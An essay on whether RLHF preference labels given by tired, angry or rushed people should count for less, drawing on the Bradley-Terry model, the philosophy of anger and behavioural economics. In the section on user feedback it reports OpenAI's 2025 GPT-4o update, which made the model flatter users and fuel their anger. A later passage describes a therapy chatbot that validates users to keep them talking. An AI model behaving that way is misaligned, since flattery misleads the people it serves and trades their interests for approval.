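# Should human feedback given while tired, angry or rushed be discounted in training?

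## How human feedback trains a model, and where a person's state can enter

Companies that build AI chat models train them partly on human opinion. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or gives an answer a score, and the company stores that judgment as a preference label. Many thousands of these labels shape how the model later answers everyone else. People are sometimes tired or angry when they give them, and often in a hurry, which raises the question of whether labels given in those states should count for less.

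Suppose a user writes that his tax return is two months overdue and asks what to do. The model produces two replies. One tells him, bluntly and correctly, that the penalty grows every month, so he should file this week even if he can't pay yet. The other tells him that lots of people fall behind, that these things tend to sort themselves out, and that he might look into his options when he feels ready. A rater, a person paid to give preference labels, has to pick one.

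### From a click to a trained model

The usual method for turning such picks into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), described the version that became standard. They started from GPT-3, a model that could continue a text fluently but often failed to follow instructions. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. RLHF itself came next, and it has three steps.

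The developer first collects labels. The contractors compared different outputs for the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, a prediction of how much people would like the reply. The link between those numbers and the raters' picks is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

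P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, a rater has a 50 per cent chance of preferring either one. If the blunt tax reply scores 0.85 higher than the soothing one, the chance that a rater prefers it is 1 / (1 + e^−0.85), or about 70 per cent. Fitting reverses this calculation. If 70 of 100 raters pick the blunt reply, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3.85 and 3 give the same probability as 0.85 and 0. A real reward model has to fit thousands of pairs at once and will not match any single pair exactly.

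In the last step, the chat model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for changing too much from its original version. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. Anything odd that the reward model learned from the earlier labels therefore affects answers that no rater saw.

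Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues said they had trained mostly on the preferences of their own labelers and researchers, not on any broader notion of human values.

### Raters, users and what is left for them to judge

Labels come from two groups of people, and a developer knows very different things about each. One group, the raters, usually works through an outside vendor. Lambert outlines a smaller contract of this kind, worth about $500,000 over six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer throws out a good part of the early batches while the two sides settle the instructions. A vendor could in principle know how long a rater has been at the screen, when she last took a break and what she was reading an hour ago, but outsiders rarely can. *Rater State Bias in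 RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the datasets open to analysis contain prompts, replies and the raters' choices, often timestamps, sometimes the rater's ID, and usually nothing about breaks or workload.

Users give feedback while they are busy with something else. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen that shows two replies side by side for the user to choose between, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) relies on a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. The paper also lists other signals, including whether the user continues the chat, the tone of his next message, and whether he returns the next day. When tone is the signal, a user's irritation is itself the label, so excluding irritated feedback would leave the developer with only feedback from contented users.

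Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do reach training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on these ratings. The update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. The same account explains that training combines weighted signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Developers therefore already give some kinds of feedback more weight than others, and the state of the person giving it would be a new criterion for setting those weights.

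Developers rely less on human labels than they did in 2022. Where a program can check the answer, as with a calculation or code that must pass tests, developers can reward correct results directly. Elsewhere, a second AI model often compares answers in a person's place. Lambert reports that machine-written text has largely replaced human writing in the sample answers that models imitate. AI-made preference labels do about as well as human ones in academic studies, but the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders don't know in what proportion they use the two. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. Evaluation has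 also become a business. Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of offering such comparisons to companies.

The judgments still left to people are mostly those with no right answer. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert says developers use preferences for such questions, like which poem is better or which tone is kinder. A rater's state can also affect these judgments the most, because no outside check can show that a tired rater chose wrongly. The tax replies fall somewhere in between, since anyone can look up the penalty rules, but no test settles how much comfort the man should get along with them.

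### Four things a bad afternoon can do

Suppose one rater compares the tax replies four times. In the morning, when she is rested, she picks the blunt one. She picks the soothing one in the seventh hour of her shift, again just after a quarrel with her brother, and again when she is working to a deadline, as raters often do. Her rater state, the passing condition in which she judges, has changed, while her character and lasting values have not. But saying that her state changed the label could mean four different things.

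Seven hours in, the rater may simply have mixed up left and right or lost the thread halfway down the page. If such slips don't consistently favour one kind of reply, they are random error. Their effect shrinks when a developer averages many labels, because on other pairs the same tiredness takes votes from the soothing reply. But clicking blindly between two replies also pulls the result towards an even split. If a fifth of the labels are random, a 70 per cent share for the blunt reply drops to 66. The gap in scores narrows, though the blunt reply stays ahead.

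Tiredness may instead push ratings in one direction. A warm, vague paragraph is easier to get through than one about penalties and dates. If tired raters generally lean towards whatever is easier to read, they shift the results systematically, and averaging doesn't remove the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk build this into the Bradley-Terry model by letting the score of each reply depend on the rater's state. In their simplest version, a fraction f of the labels comes from people in an altered state, which changes the chance that they pick a given reply by δ. The overall share of labels favouring that reply then moves by f × δ. If a fifth of the labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, the share moves by 3 points. For an evenly matched pair, it goes from 50 to 53 per cent, and the gap in scores goes from zero to about 0.12. These figures are illustrative, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk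 measured no raters and present the shift as a hypothesis for others to test.

The rater's label after the quarrel may instead record a real preference that differs from her morning one. Because she is upset herself, she may notice how the blunt reply would affect a man who is already frightened, and want the gentler one for reasons she could defend. Lambert points out that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing, which is awkward for any method that reduces them to one stable score. If he is right, the rested answer isn't automatically the true one. A reward model fitted to labels from both times of day predicts a blend of the two preferences, and the developer can't learn which should govern by collecting more labels of the same kind.

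A rater working against a timer may also have no preference at all, and click only because she has to choose before she has finished reading. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a person who scored the same routine answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A more careful second look would correct a slip, where a rater misreports a view she holds, but it can't recover a view she didn't have.

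All four cases produce the same stored record, a preference for the soothing reply. In the story, slips come with fatigue and empty clicks come with haste, but fatigue, anger and haste could each lead to any of the four cases, and several could easily occur in one afternoon.

### Where the feeling comes from

When a rater is angry, the cause of her anger matters. An incidental emotion has a cause unrelated to the thing being judged. The rater's quarrel with her brother has nothing to do with tax returns, so any effect it has on her choice is incidental. An integral emotion comes from the thing being judged. If she is angry because the soothing reply is about to cost a man several months of penalties, she is responding to a fault in the reply, and a developer who discounted her label because of that anger would discard the evidence the label was meant to provide.

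It can be hard to tell whether a feeling is incidental to the comparison. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish strain that raters may carry over from other tasks, such as sorting violent or abusive material for a safety team, from distress that arises during preference work, when the prompts themselves concern abuse or self-harm. Strain from another task is clearly incidental. Distress at a prompt is harder to classify. It has some relevance, because the user's story affects how a good reply should sound, but neither of the two replies caused it. If the next prompt asks for a holiday itinerary and the rater is still shaken, the same distress has become incidental within a minute or so.

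### What a developer can do with the label

Suppose the developer knows, or strongly suspects, that a label came from someone tired, angry or rushed. Quite a few things are open to him:

- Count it like any other label.
- Drop it.
- Down-weight it, so that it counts as, say, half a label when he fits the reward model.
- Correct it. If tired raters favour soothing replies by ten percentage points, he can take the ten points off. For this he needs the size and direction of the shift, and a hunch that there is one won't do.
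- Ask again, the next morning or after a break, and use the second answer or both.
- Change the working conditions: shorter shifts, no timer, a pause after distressing prompts. This does nothing for labels already in the database, or for a user on his phone at midnight.

Discounting means giving a label less than full weight, down to dropping it. Suppose 100 rested raters prefer the blunt tax reply by 70 to 30, and 100 tired raters prefer it by 60 to 40. If all the labels count equally, the blunt reply gets 65 per cent. Giving the tired labels half weight raises that to about 67 per cent, and dropping them raises it to 70. The change is an improvement if tiredness distorted the labels, but it loses information if the tired raters had noticed something about how the blunt reply reads at the end of a long day. Either way, dropping the tired labels halves the number of labels and raises the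 standard error of the estimate, its typical margin of chance error, from about 3.4 percentage points to 4.6.

The right treatment therefore depends on which of the four effects is present, and a developer can't tell that from the label alone. A developer who needs a general policy has three main options. The first is to count every label equally, on the grounds that slips average out and a tired or angry person's preference is still a preference. The second is to discount labels from people in a bad state, provided the developer can tell which those are. The third is to wait and ask again, as with a legal cooling-off period, a fixed time in which a person may cancel a decision or must wait before it takes effect.

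## The case for counting every label equally

Counting every label equally, however the person giving it felt, is the simplest and cheapest policy, but there are better reasons for it. Some concern what a developer owes the people who give feedback, and others concern what the developer can learn from their labels. A reason that applies to users may not apply to paid raters.

### Equal standing

A man who votes after a double shift, or while furious at the government, gets the same single vote as his rested neighbour, and few people would want it otherwise. The equal-standing argument applies this principle to AI training on three premises: a preference label is a say in how a model will treat people, a passing state such as tiredness doesn't take away an adult's right to that say, and a developer who gives someone's label half weight takes away half of that say. If all three hold, the rater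 who picked the soothing tax reply in the seventh hour of her shift is as entitled to have her label counted in full as she was that morning.

The weak premise is that a label is like a vote. A vote is an exercise of power, so it counts because of who cast it, and nobody has to show that it was correct. A paid label looks more like a measurement, and people can discard doubtful measurements without wronging anyone. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters might have. They may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for, supply evidence about something, or exercise authority, like a small legislature. Only authority gives the developer a reason to comply with a label whatever its quality. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority, but a group might acquire some if it is a random or representative sample of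 the public and the developer agrees to give it that role.

Raters hired through a vendor are hardly a random sample of the public, and developers have not always wanted one. Coyne points out that Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent. Voters are not screened for agreement. Equal weight per label also does not give each person an equal say. The contractors on that project covered more than 800 prompts each on average, and a rater who completes 2,000 comparisons has ten times the influence of one who completes 200.

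The tax replies don't help the argument either. Coyne treats factual accuracy as a matter of evidence and leaves style mostly to the company, which has a property interest in how its product sounds. On that view, raters have no right to decide what the penalty is or how much comfort a reply should offer. He would reserve authority for questions such as whether a model should take a side in a political controversy. The comparison with voting is fair on those questions, and a developer who convened a representative panel and then discounted its tired members would be doing something close to removing voters from the roll.

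Users have a stronger moral claim than hired raters because they have to live with the answers. But the users who press the thumbs buttons select themselves, so they don't represent users as a whole.

### Anger with a reason

In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Srinivasan (2018) argues that anger can be apt, meaning a fitting response to what happened, even when it makes things worse, as she grants it often does. She is replying to the familiar advice that people with a grievance shouldn't get angry because it only makes things worse. The conservative editor William F. Buckley gave roughly this advice to the novelist James Baldwin, about black Americans' anger at racism, in a 1965 debate at Cambridge. For anger to be apt, Srinivasan says, there must be a genuine moral violation, and the angry person must know of it, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. She doesn't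 claim that this list is complete.

She also describes how people avoid asking whether anger is justified. Someone who calls an angry woman shrill, for example, moves her anger from the "space of reasons" to the space of causes, considering only what produced it. A developer who discounts every angry label does much the same, because he treats anger as a source of measurement error.

The poet Audre Lorde made a related case decades earlier in *The Uses of Anger* (1981), a speech to a women's studies conference. She called anger "loaded with information and energy". She recalled a white woman who asked her to say how she felt, but not too harshly, because otherwise the woman wouldn't be able to hear it. Lorde wondered whether the obstacle was her manner or the prospect that the woman's own life might have to change.

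Suppose the man with the overdue tax return believes the soothing reply, waits until autumn and then opens the penalty notice. He goes back to the chat, presses thumbs-down and swears at the chatbot. He is angry because he knows what went wrong, and several months of penalties justify his anger. A chatbot may not commit moral violations, but the company that trained it to comfort people at their own expense perhaps does. His rating is also unusually good evidence, since he has seen how the advice turned out and no rater has.

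If the developer discounts angry feedback, this man has to fake calm for his feedback to count in full. Srinivasan calls it affective injustice when a person has to chobetween a fitting emotional response to an injustice and improving his own situation. She has victims of racism and other systematic injustice in mind, and a tax penalty is a far smaller matter, but he faces the same kind of choice.

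The argument applies best to users, but it extends to some raters. Srinivasan is wary of limiting apt anger to people with a personal connection to the wrong, so it could cover a rater who is angry on the man's behalf. It doesn't cover the rater who has just quarrelled with her brother, because nothing in either tax reply is her reason for being angry. The argument therefore defends integral anger but not incidental anger. In *Oppositional Anger*, Fakhoury (2021) disputes the condition behind this distinction, which she names the Matching Constraint and which requires a person's own reason for anger to match the fact that justifies it. But she is writing about anger at systemic injustice, and it would take a further argument to show that a family quarrel is relevant to tax advice.

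It is hard to keep the apt anger and discount the rest. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan persuasive but notes that judging anger apt requires an independent theory of morality. A developer has a similar problem, because to know whether anger at a reply was apt, he has to know whether the reply was bad, which is what he wanted to learn from the label. Counting all angry labels in full, including those from quarrels, avoids this circularity, and that is probably the best practical argument for weighting them equally.

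This argument still doesn't show that angry labels are accurate. Srinivasan values apt anger partly for its own sake, as a way of appreciating an injustice and not merely knowing about it, and she leaves open how badly it affects a person's other judgments. She cites the philosopher Glen Pettigrove, who draws on psychological studies to suggest that someone angry about work is more likely to kick the cat and to believe the cat deserves it. The man with the penalty notice is entitled to his anger, but he may still mark down the next three good answers. Lorde wanted people to listen to the content of anger, and a thumbs-down carries very little of it. A developer who agreed with her would read the man's complaint, however much weight the thumbs-down received in training.

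### No neutral state

A developer who discounts tired labels because they distort what raters really want assumes that rested labels come closer to it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) attack a similar assumption in economics. They criticise preference purification, a common method for dealing with people whose choices vary with things that shouldn't matter. Economists who use it treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

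In an experiment much like a labelling shift, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The hour of choosing hardly seems a good reason to want a different snack next week, but the experiment doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

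Purification, the attempt to work out what a person would prefer without errors of reasoning, assumes that such a preference exists. Infante and colleagues argue that its defenders implicitly picture a rational agent inside each person, with stable preferences that hunger, framing and inattention distort when the person chooses. They find no psychological basis for such an agent, and they add a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary man in a cafeteria, takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If his reasons don't settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, he can take whichever is more prominent, as Joe does, without making a reasoning error. So a person could be free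 of reasoning errors and still have no fixed preference.

Like the choice between cake and fruit, the choice of how much to comfort the man with the tax return can depend on the rater's state. A rested rater is in a particular state too, fed and relaxed and perhaps a little brisk about other people's troubles. Correcting her evening choice for tiredness only yields her morning choice, which has no special claim to be the real one. The same applies to users.

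This argument doesn't apply to the penalty for waiting. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as choosing the more expensive of two energy suppliers when their product is identical. If the tired rater preferred the soothing reply because she missed that waiting costs money, she made the same kind of mistake.

Others have tried to rescue purification. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases it on structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, so it doesn't need an inner agent. That may answer the psychological complaint, but a developer couldn't obviously use coherence alone to decide whether to drop the morning choice or the evening one. The objection from Ghafouri and colleagues is more damaging to the case for equal counting. They agree that people often construct preferences on the spot, and accept that if a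 rater picks one reply in 75 per cent of contexts, a developer can defensibly train on that as a weak preference. But they refuse to treat labels from people with no preference at all in the same way, and this objection holds even if there is no true self to recover.

The critique also doesn't establish that every label should count equally. If no state is privileged, neither is the mix of states that a vendor's schedule happens to produce. When a fifth of the labels come from the end of long shifts, equal counting gives the preferences raters express then a fifth of the influence, and longer shifts would give them more. Infante and colleagues allow for what they call regularisation, in which a decision-maker adjusts inconsistent choices to fit the model he needs, without claiming to have found what the person really wanted. A developer who fits one score to each reply has to do something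 similar. He may discount the late labels, but he can't justify it by saying that the rater would really have wanted him to.

### Tired people will read the answers

The deployment argument is that many people who read a model's answers are tired or in a hurry, so a developer who trains only on calm judgments may get a model that suits calm readers. There is some evidence for the premise about users. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour, and religion and philosophy rose in the rankings through the night. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*, requests to Claude for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m. Tax requests on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and two days later they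 dropped sharply. Neither company measured how its users felt, but many of those taxpayers were probably rushing.

The snack experiment gives some reason to doubt that rested raters can simply imagine a tired reader. Infante and colleagues explain the result by saying that hungry people picture hunger more vividly. The same may be true of fatigue. A rater working at ten in the morning may not notice that a frightened man reading at one in the morning won't get through four paragraphs on penalties.

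The argument for counting labels equally applies best to users' own feedback, because users judge an answer in whatever state they are in when they read it. A tired rater is a rough stand-in for a tired user. Her tiredness comes from the hundred comparisons she has already made, and she has no personal stake in the answer, as someone asking about their own taxes would.

The argument supports weighting labels to match the share of readers who are tired, not counting every label equally. Suppose, as before, that 70 per cent of rested raters and 60 per cent of tired ones prefer the blunt reply. If a fifth of the labels come from tired raters, counting every label equally gives the blunt reply 68 per cent support. But if half the people who ask about overdue returns are tired when they read the answer, the representative figure is 65 per cent. To reach it, the developer must count each tired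 label four times as heavily as each rested one. This would also change the answer for well-rested readers, because the usual reward model has no information about whether the reader is tired.

Tired people also don't always prefer the reply that serves them best. The man may well prefer the soothing reply at midnight, but he will still owe the penalty. The blunt reply cut to two sentences would probably serve him best, and a rested rater told to picture a tired reader might choose that version. Tired people's labels are worth considering on length, clarity and tone, but they are weaker evidence on whether a tired reader should hear bad news at all.

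### Large numbers

A developer might hope to avoid the dispute by collecting enough labels. The classic support for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. If a question has a right answer, and each judge is independently right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If tired raters identify the better tax reply 55 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 of them is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Under these conditions, weak labels are still worth having, and the developer doesn't need to know which raters were tired.

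Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took a similar approach in 2022. As Coyne recounts, they banned a few people for very poor work but didn't filter raters by agreement. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The pooling argument applies to raters and users alike, provided their errors have no common direction, because pooling can't remove a systematic shift.

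## The case for discounting: unreliable labels, and labels people would take back

The jury theorem shows that a weak label is useful, but not that it is as useful as a good one. If tired raters pick the better tax reply 55 per cent of the time and rested raters pick it 80 per cent of the time, a developer who weights their labels equally ignores a known difference in accuracy. People often confuse this argument for discounting with another, that nobody should hold people to judgments they would later take back. The two arguments need different evidence and can lead to different conclusions about the same label.

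### A label as a measurement

The reliability argument is that a label measures how good an answer is, some states make that measurement less accurate, and less accurate measurements should get less weight. The size of the discount should depend on how much accuracy the rater loses. For independent labels on a question with a right answer, the best weighting would give each tired label in the example above about a seventh of the weight of a rested one. If tired raters were right 75 per cent of the time, their labels should get about four-fifths. So the argument doesn't support dropping labels that are more accurate than chance, and it supports a heavy discount only if somebody has measured a large loss of accuracy. Discounting is also a poor remedy for systematic bias. If most tired raters prefer the soothing reply and that reply is worse, giving their labels less weight reduces the bias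 without removing it.

It is safe enough to assume that a label measures quality when the question has an answer, such as whether the penalty grows every month. But the developer has no such answer to check against when the question is how much comfort the man should get. He can't use the rested labels as the standard either, because that would assume they are better, which is the point in dispute. Under the endorsement argument, he can use the rater's own considered opinion instead.

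### What people would stand by

According to the endorsement argument, a model should follow the judgments people would stand by on reflection. People who are tired, angry or rushed can make judgments they would disown, so those judgments should count for less.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi develops a version of this idea for welfare economics and ethics. He separates a person's actual preferences, shown by what she does and says, from her informed preferences, the ones she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. An actual preference that conflicts with the informed one is mistaken, and Harsanyi would set it aside. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A. A rater who picks the soothing reply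 because she missed the line about penalties makes the same kind of mistake. But if she understood the penalties and still thinks the man needs comfort first, her preference isn't mistaken in this way, however tired she is.

Harsanyi doesn't treat strong desires as errors in themselves. He says the only way to find out what is really in a drug user's interest is to ask what the user himself concludes after careful thought. An addict who decides on reflection to quit, and shows he is serious by seeking medical help, really prefers to quit, even if he gives in whenever the craving comes. If a patient dying of cancer reflects just as carefully and decides to stay on his painkillers, then staying on them is really in his interest.

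In earlier essays, Harsanyi came closer to listing the states of mind that make someone a bad rater. Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, quotes him as setting aside preferences distorted by "carelessness, rashness, strong excitement" or anything else that hinders rational choice. That plainly covers haste and anger, and presumably tiredness too, as something else that hinders rational choice.

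Loewenstein (1996) argues in *Out of Control* that passing states he calls visceral factors can make people act against their own considered view. These include hunger, pain, craving, sleepiness, moods and emotions such as anger. They feel good or bad in themselves, and they also change how much a person wants other things. He describes the result as a gap between how much a person values something, judging by her behaviour, and how much she believes it is in her interest to value it. The gap widens as the state grows more intense. A slightly sleepy person sensibly goes home early, a sleepier one stays in bed when she had meant to get up, and a very sleepy driver may fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

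Loewenstein is describing psychology, not proposing a rule for excluding choices, but a developer could turn the idea into a rule by setting aside labels given when the gap is likely to be large. Such a rule would keep labels from mildly tired raters but exclude those from raters who just want to stop. Loewenstein reports that lawyers taking a deposition ask for background while the witness is fresh and save the damaging questions until he is tired and more likely to make mistakes, or to concede things just to end the questioning. A rater on her hundredth comparison has a similar reason to pick whatever lets her move on.

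Calm people underestimate how a strong state will change what they want, and people in a strong state underestimate how much it is changing them now. Psychologists call this a hot-cold empathy gap, and people misjudge others in the same way. Loewenstein recounts a study by Christensen-Szalanski, who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority hoped to avoid it. Most of them changed their minds, but only after labour began, and so did women who had given birth before. Loewenstein thinks the women had given too little weight to pain they weren't yet feeling. The gap shows that judgments made in the two states differ, but it can't show which one is wrong.

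### Impulsive and considered users

Designers of recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post, met this problem before chatbot designers did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. Even a host who cares only about his guests might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

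In their model, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. System 2 decides whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. If a user would like to see five posts on average, and each post has a 90 per cent chance of appealing to system 1, the model predicts that the user will see 14. A platform that treats long sessions as a sign of satisfaction would count the extra nine posts as a success.

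Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that the considered self is the real one, and they suggest ways for a platform to measure how much the impulsive self differs from it. The platform can survey people about how satisfied they were, compare how long they stayed with how long they had wanted to stay, or insert a suggested break. Users who still want to be there will carry on after the break, while those who were only hooked are likely to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues don't reject all impulsive behaviour, because some of what people consume on impulse is also what they would want on reflection. Since surveys yield far less data than clicks, they propose using surveys to learn where clicks are trustworthy. A developer who borrowed the idea would discount tired labels only on the kinds of question where tired and considered judgments differ.

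Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, draw on this model but drop the two selves. Each item has an enrichment value, which is whatever the user genuinely wants to optimise, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the item with the highest score:

score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Suppose the soothing tax reply has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8, and the blunt one has 6 and 3. With λ at 0.4, the soothing reply scores higher, at 5.6 to 4.2. With λ at 0.7, the blunt reply scores higher, at 5.1 to 3.8. The person's values are the same in both cases, but they affect the choice more when λ is higher. Anwar and colleagues assume that λ is higher when people rate something than when they choose what to consume, because rating takes more thought, but they allow temptation to affect ratings too. A natural addition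 would be that tiredness lowers λ, although they don't model this.

If their assumption is right, this literature supports discounting some kinds of feedback more than others. Whether a user keeps chatting or comes back the next day is a behavioural signal, much like whether he keeps scrolling. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes such signals as disproportionately the product of fast, emotional reactions. Anwar and colleagues also cite an experiment on Twitter in which users were more satisfied with political posts selected by their stated preferences than with those selected by their engagement. A paid rater who compares two replies is closer to stating a preference, so the gap between her impulsive and considered judgments is probably smaller.

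Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the two-system model to chatbots, and notes that training with the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's preferences are consistent. One of his examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even when this delays progress. In his mathematical model, users can steer such a system towards their considered interests only if they plan far enough ahead, because they must give up something now to send the right signal. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that only registers strong disinterest, makes this much easier. A developer who offered one would let users say which of their own reactions shouldn't count, and wouldn't have to guess who was tired, angry or rushed.

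### Mistakes without a true self

A developer can exclude some labels without believing in an inner rational agent, the idea that Infante and colleagues criticize and that talk of two selves suggests. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) shows how to do this using only a person's choices and evidence about the conditions in which she made them.

Bernheim and Rangel start by respecting every choice. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available. If a rater picks a blunt reply over a soothing one in the morning and reverses her choice at night, she unambiguously chooses neither, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that result. An analyst who wants a more definite answer may delete some choices but has to justify each deletion. Their main test is whether the person misperceived her options. She may have attended to only some of them,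 failed to remember a relevant fact, forecast the consequences wrongly, or learned too slowly from experience.

Evidence that a choice was a mistake has to come from outside the choice itself. Suppose a man chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, he may not have been able to read the written part, so his choice of x is the better guide to what he wants. Bernheim and Rangel also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know the traffic comes from the right. We can say they didn't mean to walk in front of a car without a theory of their deeper preferences. On this account, a mistake is a choice made in suspect conditions that the person's choices in sound conditions contradict.

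A short question about what each tax reply advised could show whether the rater had noticed the penalty. If she had, the test gives no reason to exclude her label, even if she was exhausted.

Bernheim and Rangel don't treat moods or hunger as reasons to exclude a choice. They count hunger as part of the outcome, because how good a meal is depends on how hungry the eater is. A midnight user's tiredness is likewise part of the outcome, because the user reads the answer while tired. When a paid rater labels an answer, somebody else reads it, so her tiredness fits what Bernheim and Rangel call an ancillary condition, a feature of the choosing that may affect a choice but shouldn't matter to whoever acts on it. But that classification doesn't settle which of her two labels to believe.

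### Where the arguments disagree

A tired rater might pick the soothing reply and be ready to pick it again the next day after a good night's sleep. Under the endorsement argument, her label gets full weight because she stands by it, but it may get less under the reliability argument. If the developer knows only that she was tired, he would treat her label as part of a less accurate batch. If he learns that she would repeat it, he can rule out a random slip, but she might miss the penalty both times. Harsanyi would favor the reliability argument in that case, since he requires the person to be informed as well as reflective. Bernheim and Rangel would find both days' labels suspect, but they would need a choice she made knowing the facts before they called either one a mistake.

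The man who opened the penalty notice is the reverse case. He was right that the soothing reply was bad, but he said so by swearing at the chatbot, and a week later he is embarrassed about the language. On reliability, his feedback deserves full weight. Whether he would disown it depends on what the developer recorded. He stands by the thumbs-down. But if the training signal was the tone of his message, the developer recorded what he regrets, and the endorsement argument would discount it even though it pointed to a real fault. I think reliability gives the better answer here, because regretting how he phrased the complaint doesn't withdraw it.

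A calm rater who listens to a podcast and clicks on whichever reply is on the left produces labels that are nearly worthless as measurements. She might not take any of them back, since she has no considered view for them to contradict. Harsanyi's list covers carelessness, and Bernheim and Rangel would exclude her labels because she never took in the options. But a rule based only on tiredness, anger and haste would count her labels in full and discount those of a tired colleague who reads every line. These states are sometimes poor proxies for whether a label is unreliable or whether the rater would take it back.

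### Who reflects, and who draws the line

Heath objects that somebody has to apply Harsanyi's test, deciding how much reflection is enough and which information is relevant. To imagine being Paul, Peter must choose among several possible Pauls, some reasonable and some not, and Heath thinks he will inevitably use his own standards. Heath cites the biblical Naboth, who refused a fair price for his vineyard and, in the view Heath endorses, had a right to be irrational. That point has less force for a paid rater, who is judging an answer for somebody else, than for a user whose feedback concerns how a model should treat him.

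Peter may well favour whichever Paul is more cautious or better at explaining himself. A rater who expects to defend her choice tomorrow may lean towards the reply with dates and figures, because "it seemed kinder" is harder to argue for. Considered choices can also be aspirational. *Recommendation and Temptation* gives the example of a co-author who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. A model trained only on what people endorse might likewise give many answers that people admire but don't read. Harsanyi can reply that reflection needn't favour restraint, as his cancer patient shows. That is true of the definition, but people asked to reflect may still be biased towards restraint.

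A rater who reviews her evening labels is also in some mood when she does so, and she may be keen to look consistent. Loewenstein adds that people forget over time how strongly a state influenced them, until their own past behaviour puzzles them. So a rater may disown a label because she no longer remembers what she had noticed. Asking her whether the original label or the later review should count won't help. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choosing between earlier choices is just one more choice, made at a particular moment and usually at a distance from the experience, and that if it has to be judged too, there is no obvious place to stop. The developer can't simply go with what she picks most often either, because someone who is usually rushed may judge best on the rare afternoon when she isn't.

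These are serious objections to treating the calm self as the authority. They are much weaker objections to excluding only demonstrable mistakes, which doesn't require a judge unaffected by mood. To show that a rater overlooked the penalty, a developer needs to know what she read but doesn't have to decide which mood reflects her real self.

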